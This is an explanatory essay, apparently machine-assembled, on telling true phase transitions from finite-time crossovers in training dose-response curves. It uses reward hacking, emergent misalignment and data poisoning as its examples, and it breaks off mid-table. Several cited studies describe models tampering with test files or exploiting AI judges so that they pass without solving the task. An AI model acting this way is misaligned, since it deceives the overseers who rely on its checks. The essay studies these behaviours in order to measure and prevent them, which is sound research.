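# Finite-time crossovers and phase transitions in training: how to tell them apart

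## What a steep dose-response curve leaves undecided

Machine-learning researchers often train the same model several times while changing one factor, such as the share of harmful examples in the data, the size of a bonus for exploration, or the learning rate. When they plot some behaviour of the finished models against that factor, the curve is often flat at first and then climbs steeply over a narrow range. Many call such a climb a threshold or a phase transition, by analogy with water, which freezes at a definite temperature. The climb may reflect a real transition, but it can also appear because some runs had time to develop the behaviour before training ended and others did not.

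Take reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The model writes a program, automatic tests grade it, and the training algorithm makes well-graded answers more likely. Some of the tasks are exploitable: the model can pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by rewriting the tests. This is *reward hacking*. Suppose a team trains five copies of a model for 300 updates each, with exploitable tasks making up 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 per cent of the total. At the end the copies hack on 0, 1, 3, 65 and 90 per cent of the exploitable tasks. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

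The *dose* is the share of exploitable tasks, which varies between runs; physicists would call it the control parameter. The *horizon*, T, is 300 updates, and the *outcome* is the hacking rate at the horizon. The *dose-response curve* plots outcome against dose. The *midpoint dose*, d\*(T), is the dose at which the outcome is halfway between its low and high levels, here about 6.7 per cent by linear interpolation. The long-run outcome is the state a run would settle into if nobody stopped it, and the *critical dose*, d_c, is the dose at which that state changes. The critical dose does not depend on T and may not exist. The team has measured d\*(300) but not d_c.

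Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show how much the length of a training run can matter in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted known biases in an AI judge and trained a small language model against it in eight settings. Hacking began in six of them, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. It never appeared in the other two, but they suspect that the model may need many more steps. If they had stopped every run at step 200, they would have counted three hackable settings instead of six.

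### Is there a safe dose?

If the hypothetical team's 4 per cent run lies below a critical dose, the team can safely leave 4 per cent of tasks exploitable however long it trains. The other possibility is a *finite-time crossover*, a steep change in outcome that appears only because the experimenter stopped the runs at a particular time. In that case, the model in the 4 per cent run would have started hacking with more training. Longer training would lower the threshold, so a dose could be called safe only for a given length of training.

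People read such curves as limits. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), a study of fine-tuning on incorrect answers, concludes that performance and alignment can collapse once more than 10 to 25 per cent of the data is bad. It also advises that less fine-tuning is safer than more, which suggests that the limit depends on the amount of training as well as the percentage of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies how training on narrow faults, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. With the data set fixed at 6,000 examples, this misalignment appeared when between 25 and 75 per cent of the data was malicious, depending on the subject. Yet an internal feature associated with misalignment was already active at 5 per cent, where the behavioural tests still gave a score of zero. A sweep across mixtures cannot show whether this activity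 is the early stage of a process that more training would bring out in the model's behaviour or a precursor that would stay small.

A threshold measured at 300 updates is enough for a team whose runs always last 300 updates, as long as nothing else changes. But if the threshold comes from the horizon, it will move with anything that speeds training up or slows it down. *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, supports the common belief that sampling more answers per task makes hacking start earlier. It also reports that choosing a better curriculum and identifying risky tasks delayed the onset by 96.6 per cent. At a fixed horizon, an experimenter could easily mistake a delay of that size for prevention.

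Some published results look very much like crossovers. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect secretly rewarded a one-billion-parameter model for using a particular word in its stories. The dose is how often the model used the word before training.

| Rewarded word | Initial frequency | Steps until half of the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
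| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100, still rising) |

If these runs had been stopped at step 15, the threshold would have appeared to lie between 1.56 and 7.81 per cent. At step 20 it would have appeared to lie between 0.47 and 1.56 per cent, and at step 50 between 0.16 and 0.31 per cent. Prime Intellect concludes that no rarity is safe. A handful of words tested on one small model can't establish that, especially since the words differ in meaning as well as frequency, but within the range tested the threshold clearly depends on when the runs are stopped.

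A larger experiment points the same way. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model against AI judges that accept certain worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. For each pattern of worthless answer, they computed an *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded responses per step at the start of training. In their main runs, of 300 steps each, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Among the patterns that did take hold, the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset. A constant exposure of 1.92 would produce 576 rewarded responses in 300 steps, which is within that range, so the apparent floor is about where the length of the runs would put it. Run length does not explain every case, however, because on easy problems some patterns with exposures as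 high as 9.4 did not take hold.

A low rate at the end of a run does not always mean that the behavior is just developing slowly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested this possibility after easier training data had reduced hacking at 400 steps. It extended the runs to 800 steps and found nearly identical rates.

Both patterns can occur in one experiment. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle in which a model can either find the right expression or tamper with the test file. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 worked examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent demonstrated the tampering. The dose is this share, and every task was exploitable. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three doses ended near a hacking rate of 0.8, and the dose affected only how quickly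 the model got there. In two Qwen models, the 5 per cent runs levelled off lower, at about 0.19 and 0.40, while the higher doses reached 0.45 to 0.52.

The Llama result makes a low hacking rate in the same paper harder to interpret. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned that model on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2 per cent were hacking demonstrations, it hacked less than 20 per cent of the time. The difference from the later runs could reflect a threshold between 1.2 and 5 per cent. But if the dose affects only how fast hacking develops from 5 per cent upwards, the 1.2 per cent run may just have been slower still. The two data sets also differ in size, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

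### Three events that share a name

The phrase "phase transition" makes all this harder to discuss, because machine-learning authors use it for three different events.

Some sudden changes happen during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks the words a small model produces during training and finds a narrow range of steps in which several statistics of correct and incorrect words shift together. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, lists two better-known examples: grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples begins to generalise much later, and the formation of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

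A sudden change across doses compares the end points of many runs. This is the event on which the safe-dose question turns.

Sudden changes can also appear across model sizes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied the capability of reinforcement-learning agents, including their model capacity. They found thresholds, which they called phase transitions, at which the agents' behaviour shifted and the true reward fell sharply.

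A sudden change during training is not evidence of a critical dose. In Prime Intellect's experiments, hacking typically rose from near zero to half of all responses in about 20 steps, yet the company found no minimum dose for this to happen. A critical dose can also exist without a sudden change, if it separates two long-run outcomes that runs approach only gradually. A larger model may also learn faster per update, so a size threshold measured at a fixed horizon is ambiguous in the same way as a dose threshold.

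*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) varies the learning rate over five values for ten sentences and reports an "empirical phase boundary" between two shapes of trajectory within a run, a sharp jump and a slow drift. This result shows that the learning rate affects how a run proceeds, but it does not establish whether the long-run outcome changes at the boundary.

### Singularities, bifurcations and crossovers

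In physics the term has a strict meaning. The equilibrium properties of a material follow from a function called the free energy, and a phase transition is a point at which that function is singular: it, or one of its derivatives, jumps or diverges. Borgs, Rakow and Kappler, in *The crossover from first to second-order finite-size scaling*, study a lattice of microscopic magnets in an external field. On an infinite lattice, at low temperature, the average magnetisation jumps from m₋ to m₊ at one exact value of the field. On a finite lattice it cannot jump. It climbs smoothly, and its steepest slope grows with the volume V of the lattice:

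χ_max(V) ≈ β · ((m₊ − m₋)/2)² · V + (χ₊ + χ₋)/2

Here χ is the slope of magnetisation against field, β is the inverse temperature, and χ₊ and χ₋ are the slopes on either side of the jump. The slope becomes infinite only as V goes to infinity. A neural network has finitely many parameters, so no single network undergoes a phase transition in this sense. A claim of a phase transition can only be about whether the change sharpens across a series of increasingly large systems.

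Dynamical systems theory offers a weaker meaning of "transition" that does not need an infinite system. Training repeatedly applies a rule that turns a model's current parameters into the next ones. Under such a rule, a run may settle into a stable state, one it returns to after a small disturbance. A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of these states as the dose passes a critical value, d_c. A genuine transition in training is a bifurcation in which the stable long-run outcome changes. Farid calls a spike in the training loss a bifurcation only when one can show that a parameter crosses a stability threshold.

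*Rate or Fate?* (2026) contains a clean example. A model answers questions, and an unreliable checker accepts right answers at a rate TPR and wrong answers at a rate FPR. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. Under a common training algorithm, GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same question, p changes as

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)², with J = TPR − FPR

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the spread of the rewards. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the matter. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative, they take over. At J = 0 nothing moves. That critical value stays where it is however long one trains.

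The size of J affects the speed, and this has an awkward consequence. A run with J just below zero is heading for all wrong answers but may look unchanged at any horizon a laboratory can afford. If training starts with few wrong answers, the measured midpoint will therefore lie some way below J = 0 and creep towards it as T grows. A moving midpoint does not by itself rule out a critical dose; what counts is where it is moving to. (The equation also treats the checker's two error rates as constant, and in practice they may drift as the model changes.)

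In general, a *crossover* is a change from one regime to another with no singularity in between. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives a crossover between two scaling laws, with a crossover time that scales as an inverse power of the poisoned share of the data. Which law an experimenter observes therefore depends on both the amount of poison and the length of training. In the finite-time crossover of a dose-response curve, the dose determines when the behaviour appears, and a run shows the behaviour only if it appears before the run ends. Simple growth models explain how a smooth difference in growth can produce such a steep curve.

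### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

Genuine transitions differ in how the long-run outcome changes at the critical dose. Let x be the strength of some behaviour, in arbitrary units, and suppose that it grows as

dx/dt = (d − d_c)x − x²

The only stable state is x = 0 below d_c and x = d − d_c above it. The transition is *continuous* because the stable value of x rises steadily from zero as the dose increases past d_c. Since each dose has only one stable state, a clean model and one that already shows the behaviour reach the same state at a given dose.

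Now let the behaviour reinforce itself at first and saturate later:

dx/dt = (d − d_c)x + x² − x³

A clean model still stays clean until the dose reaches d_c, where its outcome jumps from 0 to 1 in a *discontinuous* transition. For doses between d_c − 1/4 and d_c, both the clean state and a strongly corrupted state are stable, so the outcome depends on where the model started. This dependence is called *hysteresis*. It matters for safety because a dose that never corrupts a clean model may still be too high to let a corrupted one recover.

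Physicists call discontinuous phase transitions first-order and the usual continuous kind second-order. The model of Borgs and colleagues has both. Below a critical temperature, the magnetisation jumps as the field changes, and this jump shrinks continuously to zero as the temperature rises to the critical value.

Hysteresis normally occurs only in discontinuous transitions, and not in all of them. In the equation from *Rate or Fate?*, the long-run share of wrong answers jumps from 0 to 1 as J changes sign. But for each sign of J only one outcome is stable, and every run that starts strictly between the two extremes ends there. Failing to find hysteresis is therefore weak evidence against a genuine transition.

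### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of statistical models in which many parameter settings can produce the same function. It defines a *Bayesian phase transition* as a sudden shift of the posterior, the distribution of how plausible each parameter setting is given the data, from one region of parameter space to another as the number of training samples passes a critical value. Such a shift can also follow a change in the distribution that generates the data, and changing the dose often changes that distribution. Proponents regard this as a first-order transition in the physicist's sense because the posterior can be written in the same form as the equilibrium distribution of a physical system.

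In a *dynamical phase transition*, the optimiser's path is influenced first by one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and then by another. In the clearest case, the loss curve has two plateaus with a drop between them. Proponents of the theory say that the deep-learning literature has no agreed formal definition of this kind of transition and that theirs is a working one. They add that there may be no clear plateau in larger systems.

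The two notions are connected because critical points of the loss also dominate the phases of Bayesian learning. A drop seen during training may therefore reflect an underlying Bayesian transition. Researchers have found evidence for this in a toy network. At the time, they considered it likely, but not established, that Bayesian transitions exist in realistic networks.

The Bayesian posterior depends on the data and the model, not on how many updates an optimiser has made. A transition in the posterior at some share of exploitable tasks would be a reason to look for a critical dose there on the dose-response curve, but an optimiser might still need far more than 300 updates to cross from one region to the other, or might never cross.

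## How a run of fixed length produces a steep curve

Two simple growth models show how a steep dose-response curve can arise with or without a critical dose. In both, x is the share of a model's responses that show some behaviour, such as hacking. Every run starts at x₀ = 0.01, so the model hacks in 1% of its responses before training.

### Growth with and without a critical dose

In model A, the behaviour grows as

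dx/dt = s · d · x(1 − x)

where t counts training steps, d is the dose and s is a constant that sets the speed. The factor x reflects the fact that reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model already gives, so a behaviour that appears more often earns more reward. The factor 1 − x slows the growth as the clean responses run out. At any dose above zero the behaviour keeps growing until x reaches 1, so model A has no critical dose.

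The equation becomes simple when x is replaced by its log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), which are negative below one half and positive above it. In model A the log-odds rise at the constant speed s·d. After T steps they stand at

ln(x/(1 − x)) = −L + s·d·T, with L = ln((1 − x₀)/x₀) = 4.6

which gives x(T) = 1/(1 + e^(L − sdT)). The share reaches one half when s·d·T = L, so the midpoint dose is d\*(T) = L/(sT).

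Model B adds a critical dose:

dx/dt = s · (d − d_c) · x(1 − x)

As in the equation from *Rate or Fate?*, the sign of one factor, here d − d_c, determines the long-run outcome. The behaviour dies out if the dose is below d_c and takes over if it is above. The solution is the same as before with d − d_c in place of d, so the midpoint dose is d_c + L/(sT).

With s = 0.01 per step and d_c = 0.2, the midpoints are:

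| Horizon (steps) | Midpoint dose, model A | Midpoint dose, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 4,000 | 0.115 | 0.315 |
| 16,000 | 0.029 | 0.229 |

A team working with model B would measure a threshold of 0.66 after 1,000 steps, more than three times the true critical dose, d_c. It would need to train for about 23,000 steps to bring the midpoint within 10 per cent of d_c. A dose of 0.4 would look fairly harmless at 1,000 steps, with a hacking rate of 7 per cent, but with longer training the behaviour would take over completely.

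At any single horizon, both models produce the same S-shaped curve, with model B's shifted to the right by 0.2. After 1,000 steps, model A climbs from 10 to 90 per cent between doses of 0.24 and 0.68, and model B between 0.44 and 0.88. A sigmoid fits both curves perfectly and gives a midpoint and a steepness for each. A version of model A that starts from 0.14 per cent instead of 1 per cent matches model B's 1,000-step curve at every dose. A good sigmoid fit is therefore not evidence for a critical dose.

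Real runs do not follow these equations exactly. Prime Intellect's rare-word experiment varied the starting share x₀ and not the growth rate, so model A predicts that the time to reach one half is proportional to ln((1 − x₀)/x₀). If the growth rate is set from "Forgotten", which took 11 steps, the model predicts 18 or 19 steps for "Midnight", which took 18. But it predicts only 24 steps for "Ocean" and 26 for "Copper", which took 44 and 45. This may be because a very rare word is missing from many batches of stories, and a word that does not appear earns no reward. The models are useful for working out what a test can and can't detect, but much less useful for forecasting a particular run.

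### Why the curve gets steeper with training

Researchers sometimes take a curve that sharpens with more training as a sign that a transition is coming into focus. In both models the slope of the curve is

dx/dd = s·T·x(1 − x)

which is largest at the midpoint, where it equals sT/4. Training four times as long makes the curve four times as steep, whether or not there is a critical dose. In the magnets that Borgs and colleagues study, a slope that grows in proportion to the volume marks a real transition. Model A's slope grows just as steadily with training time, and all it approaches is a step at zero dose.

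On a logarithmic dose axis, however, which suits sweeps that double the dose from one run to the next, longer training shifts model A's curve to the left without changing its shape. The outcome depends on dose and training time only through their product, so quadrupling the training time has the same effect as quadrupling every dose. The slope at the midpoint, measured against ln d, is L/4 at every horizon.

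| Horizon (steps) | Slope against dose, both models | Slope against ln dose, model A | Slope against ln dose, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 1.15 | 3.15 |
| 16,000 | 40 | 1.15 | 9.15 |

An equivalent check that doesn't require slopes is to divide the dose that produces a 90 per cent outcome by the dose that produces a 10 per cent outcome. This ratio is 2.8 at all three horizons in model A, but falls from 2.0 to 1.4 to 1.1 in model B.

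Sharpening against the logarithm of dose is thus some evidence for a critical dose, but not proof. It separates the two models because the growth rate in model A is proportional to dose. If the rate were instead proportional to e^(−c/d), where d is the dose and c is a constant, growth would become extremely slow at low doses without ever stopping. The curve would then also sharpen on the logarithmic axis, although slowly, even though there would be no critical dose.

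### Steepness that comes from the scoring

The choice of metric can also make a curve steep. The best-known argument about this concerned model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes tasks on which language models perform near chance up to a critical scale and well above chance beyond it, and calls this change a phase transition. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness often came from the scoring.

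Suppose a model gets each token (a word or part of a word) of an answer right with probability p, and p rises gradually with the model's size. If the answer has k tokens and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the score is roughly p^k. For k = 5, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the score from 0.03 to 0.59. The number of wrong tokens, about k(1 − p), falls linearly with p, from 2.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted token errors to rescore the same outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks, and the jumps became steady improvements. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. A test with 100 questions can't reliably detect a success rate well below 1 per cent, so the flat part of a curve looks flatter than it is. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted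 for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also made a family of image-compressing networks appear to acquire a sudden skill, although the networks' error fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images reconstructed to within a strict cut-off.

The same thing can happen to a dose-response curve. Suppose a hack takes five separate moves, each move spreads through the model's responses according to model A, and the grader counts only complete hacks. If the moves are independent, the measured rate is x⁵. After 1,000 steps, the curve has a midpoint of 0.65 and a slope there of 3.2, compared with 0.46 and 2.5 for a single move. Model B, scored in the ordinary way, has a midpoint of 0.66. So a strict grader can move the midpoint about as far as a critical dose of 0.2 would.

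A hard cut-off can have a more drastic effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the example of a score that rises with the logarithm of model size while the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded ability jumps from 0 to 1 even though the score itself rises smoothly. When scores vary between test questions, the questions cross the threshold at different points, so the curve is more gradual. Its steepness then depends partly on how similar the questions are, which has nothing to do with training.

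### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an artefact, and some later replies found exceptions. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), points to tasks such as modular arithmetic and transcription into the phonetic alphabet, where discontinuities remain under the other metrics. It also criticises Schaeffer and colleagues' score for detecting emergence across BIG-Bench. Four models with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get a score of 8.5, too low to count as emergence, despite the obvious jump at the end.

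*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots performance against the pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On two collections of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems, models of three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For the exam questions, the researchers repeated the analysis with the probability assigned to the correct answer and with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The improvement still began at a threshold, which all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain. But loss measures how far a model has progressed, so a threshold in loss doesn't show whether a model trained on less of some ingredient would eventually reach it.

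In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion of exam questions in a model's training data. They reset the upper layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and retrained 80 copies on each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the copies split into a group that still failed and a group that had learned the format. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so the scoring method had not created it.

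That rules out one explanation for the steep climb between 5 and 20 per cent, but not the finite-time one. Every copy trained for two epochs, or passes through the data, so the copies that failed might have succeeded with more training. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model three times as large needed a smaller share of exam questions. But they trained that model for five epochs, so some of its advantage could come from the longer training.

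*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* answers the metric objection by noting that the statistics it tracks are continuous, and it takes their simultaneous jumps as a sign of real reorganisation. This agreement makes it less likely that the jumps are an artefact of any one statistic. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistics all describe the words the model produces, and a single change in those words could move them together.

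*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanism.

### Phantom transitions in fine-tuning

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* looks for the mechanism behind one jump. The physicists Prakash and Dontabhaktuni chose ten sentences in which the correct word competes with a close synonym, such as "longing" with "yearning". They fine-tuned small language models to give the correct word and took measurements after every step.

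Their main measurement is an *order parameter*, a physicist's term for a quantity whose value shows which phase a system is in. A language model represents each token by a vector, called its embedding, and similar words have embeddings that point in similar directions. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to token i, and let G be the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With g as the correct word and c as its nearest competitor, the order parameter is

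Φ = Σᵢ pᵢ (G²ᵢg − G²ᵢc) = (p_g − p_c)(1 − G²gc) + (contribution of all other tokens)

Φ is positive when the correct word leads. For "longing" and "yearning", G is about 0.85, so the first term includes only 28 per cent of the correct word's lead. In SmolLM-360M, a 360-million-parameter model, Φ for "longing" hardly changed at first, then jumped by 0.69 in the ninth step. For "purpose", whose nearest competitor is much less similar, Φ rose steadily from the start.

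Such a jump suggests *spontaneous symmetry breaking*, in which a system balanced between equivalent states tips into one of them, as a magnet does when it cools. On this reading, the two almost parallel embeddings are the balanced states, and their overlap sets the height of a barrier. To test this, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni repeated the training with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The embeddings could not move, so if the jump were a transition in their geometry, it should not have happened again.

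In Pythia-70M, the jumps appeared anyway. Even in ordinary fine-tuning of SmolLM-360M, the overlaps had changed by less than 0.0002 over 50 steps. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni therefore reject symmetry breaking and call the transitions phantoms. They attribute the jumps to the *softmax*, the function that turns a model's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. In their account, the gap between the logits of the two words grows smoothly at a rate of about η(1 − G), where η is the learning rate. The probabilities stay almost still while the gap is small and change quickly once it is large enough. The correct word wins within T steps only if

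η · T · (1 − G) ≳ 1

This condition has the same form as the one for model A, s·d·T ≥ L, with the learning rate as the dose, so the minimum learning rate falls as training gets longer. The study's main result, predicting the critical learning rate of an unseen model to within 2.1 per cent, is consistent with this interpretation. The study defines that rate as the lowest at which the correct word wins within the training budget, so it is a midpoint dose, not a critical dose in the sense used here.

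The LoRA results were mixed in the other models. The number of sentences with sharp jumps fell from nine out of ten to none in SmolLM-360M and from ten to none in GPT-2-medium, but stayed at ten in LLaMA-3.2-1B. An earlier version of the paper attributed the LLaMA result to a separate output matrix that could still change. The researchers later found that this model has no such matrix, and they now call the result unexplained. The result doesn't support the symmetry-breaking explanation, since those jumps also happened with the embeddings frozen.

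The jumps disappeared in SmolLM-360M under LoRA. Freezing the embeddings may have removed them, or it may only have slowed training so much that they did not appear within 50 steps. The runs with and without LoRA used the same learning rate and number of steps, but the researchers estimate that this model needs a learning rate about 35 times higher under LoRA to make the same progress. Most of the sentences that resolved under LoRA did so after step 30, and "longing" did not resolve at all.

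The evidence that the jump comes entirely from the softmax is also weaker than the evidence against symmetry breaking. At the step where Φ for "longing" rose by 0.69, the measured logit gap grew by only 0.009. A softmax cannot amplify a change that much, because between two options the probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in the logit gap. For the correct word to go from a probability of 0.5 to 0.95, as it did in that step, its log-odds against all other words must rise by 2.9. The measured gap compares only two words and uses embeddings scaled to the same length, whereas the model's real logits also depend on the embeddings' lengths. So the real logits probably changed abruptly as well. Freezing the embeddings rules out a transition in them, but LoRA still changes the attention layers, and the experiment does not show that everything there changed smoothly.

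### What to report beside a thresholded score

The hacking rate is often the number that matters in practice, so a team should keep reporting it. A continuous measurement beside it shows how much of the curve's steepness comes from the scoring.

| Thresholded score | Continuous measurement | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present or absent | Log-odds of the behaviour, estimated from many samples | Very rare behaviours need very many samples |
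| Exact match with a target answer | Number of wrong tokens, or the largest loss on any one token | Useful only when there is a fixed target |
| Correct choice among options | Probability of the correct option, or Brier score | The Brier score can improve while accuracy stays at chance |
| Score above a cut-off | The full distribution of raw scores | Raw scores from different graders may not be comparable |

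Zhao and colleagues replace exact match with the largest loss on any one token. A single bad token makes an exact match fail, and the largest loss comes from that token but changes continuously. The warning about the Brier score comes from Du and colleagues, who saw it improve before their models did better than guessing.

Log-odds turn the S-shaped curves of the two growth models into straight lines. Over a run of T steps, the log-odds change by sT·d in model A and by sT·(d − d_c) in model B. In model B, the change is therefore zero at the critical dose, d_c, however long the run is. At a dose of 0.1, for example, 1,000 steps raise the hacking rate from 1 to 2.7 per cent in model A and lower it from 1 to 0.4 per cent in model B. With 100 test responses, a team would expect about three hacks in model A and none or one in model B, which is too small a difference to rely on. Several thousand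 responses would easily distinguish the two. In a real run, however, the direction of the change is only a clue, because a behaviour that shrinks early in training may start to grow later.

Averages can also hide abrupt changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the overall loss into the losses of groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements in some groups that were hidden by the smooth total. In a dose sweep, a few types of task might switch to hacking abruptly at different doses, yet produce a gentle curve on average. Reporting the continuous measurement separately for each type of task, and for more than one wording of the prompt, would reveal these switches.

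## Which clock to compare runs on

Both growth models, A (without a critical dose) and B (with one), describe growth over training steps. Real runs with the same number of steps can differ in how much dosed data they used or how far the weights moved. A *clock* is the quantity an experimenter uses to measure how far a run has gone, and *clock matching* means comparing runs at equal values of that quantity. A dose-response curve that is steep at equal steps may be flat at equal numbers of dosed examples, so whether there appears to be a threshold can depend on the clock.

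### What each clock holds fixed

| Clock | What equal values hold fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser updates | Number of changes to the weights | Size of each change, content of the batches |
| Tokens | Amount of text processed | Share of the text that is dosed |
| Dosed examples | Total exposure to the ingredient | Amount of clean data, number of updates |
| Compute | Number of arithmetic operations | Model size, split between writing answers and learning from them |
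| Cumulative learning rate | Sum of the learning rates over all updates | Direction of the updates |
| Updates with a non-zero learning signal | Number of updates that taught the model something | Strength and direction of the signal |
| Distance from the initial model | Total change in the weights or outputs | Direction of the change, time it took |
| Training loss | How well the model fits a chosen set of data | Time it took, behaviour on other data |

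An experimenter can set the number of updates, the number of dosed examples and the learning rates before training begins. In ordinary fine-tuning, the tokens and compute are also known in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so both depend on the length of its answers, which may change during training. The number of updates with a learning signal, the distance and the loss are results of the run, and the dose can affect all three.

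Two runs matched on number of examples may not be matched on number of tokens. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful and safe data in alternation, to see whether the safe data would undo the damage. The safe financial examples turned out to be much longer than the original ones. After normalising the data, the researchers saw a trend towards realignment. Steps are also not equivalent across training methods. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, misalignment appeared in far fewer steps of supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies given answers, than of reinforcement learning.

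### Equal steps, unequal training

GRPO scores the answers to a question only against each other, so the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. The dose can change how often this happens.

Suppose a team samples a group of eight answers per task, and a group is informative only if it contains both successes and failures. The model solves ordinary tasks half the time, so 99 per cent of their groups are informative. The exploitable tasks are too hard for it to solve honestly, and it passes them only by hacking, in 1 per cent of its answers, so only 8 per cent of their groups are informative. A batch of 100 tasks therefore has about 90 informative groups when the dose of exploitable tasks is 10 per cent, but only about 53 when it is 50 per cent. As hacking spreads, more of the exploitable tasks' groups become informative, until almost every answer to those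 tasks is a hack and almost no group contains a failure, so no fixed conversion between steps and informative groups will hold for the whole run.

Filters that discard training data also complicate the choice of clock. *Accelerating Inference of Masked Image Generators via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards groups whose rewards vary unusually little and samples new ones, which keeps the number of groups per update constant but increases the compute per update. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) removes training examples whose estimated value falls below zero, so the share removed changes as the model changes. It tests this filter on preference data with different levels of mismatch. If such a filter removes more examples at higher doses, runs at different doses also differ in how much training they get.

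The remedy is to count the data the model trains on. *Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification* (2026) reports the total number of samples used for gradient updates, along with "effective epochs", a normalised measure of the same thing. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of training a model on filtered answers, and match the amount of data left after filtering. But they also note that fine-tuning on the majority answer discards the answers that lost the vote, whereas reinforcement learning makes them less likely, a difference that a count would miss.

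### Matching one clock unmatches another

If two runs use batches of 100 examples, one with a dose of 1 per cent and the other with 10 per cent, then after 1,000 steps the first model has seen 1,000 dosed examples and the second has seen 10,000. The lower-dose run needs ten times as many steps to reach the same number of dosed examples.

| Run | Dosed examples | Clean examples | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
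| 10%, 1,000 steps | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| 1%, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| 1%, 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 |

The longer run contains eleven times as many clean examples as the 10 per cent run. If clean examples gradually undo the behaviour, the longer run will end with less of it, even though both runs contain the same number of dosed examples. The team could instead keep to 1,000 steps and use batches of 1,000 examples at the lower dose. That would equalise both updates and dosed examples, but the run would still contain 990,000 clean examples, and the larger batches would make each update less noisy. Runs at different doses cannot match in both dosed examples and total examples, because the dose is the ratio between them.

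Comparing the same runs on two clocks, training steps and dosed examples seen, can help show how the dose affects the outcome. If the outcomes differ at equal steps but match at equal numbers of dosed examples, the dose probably matters through total exposure. If they differ on both clocks, the clean examples, the number of updates or a critical dose may be involved.

### The collapse test

Physicists call it a *data collapse* when curves from different systems coincide after rescaling. Model A's outcome depends only on the product d·T, which is proportional to the number of dosed examples when the batch size is fixed, so all of its curves collapse on the dosed-example clock. Model B's curves do not collapse on this clock because its outcome depends on (d − d_c)·T.

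The table compares runs with the same product, 800, using the earlier values of s = 0.01, d_c = 0.2 and a starting share of 1 per cent. The last column shows a variant of model A in which growth is proportional to the square of the dose.

| Dose | Steps | Model A | Model B | Growth ∝ d², no critical dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
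| 0.2 | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

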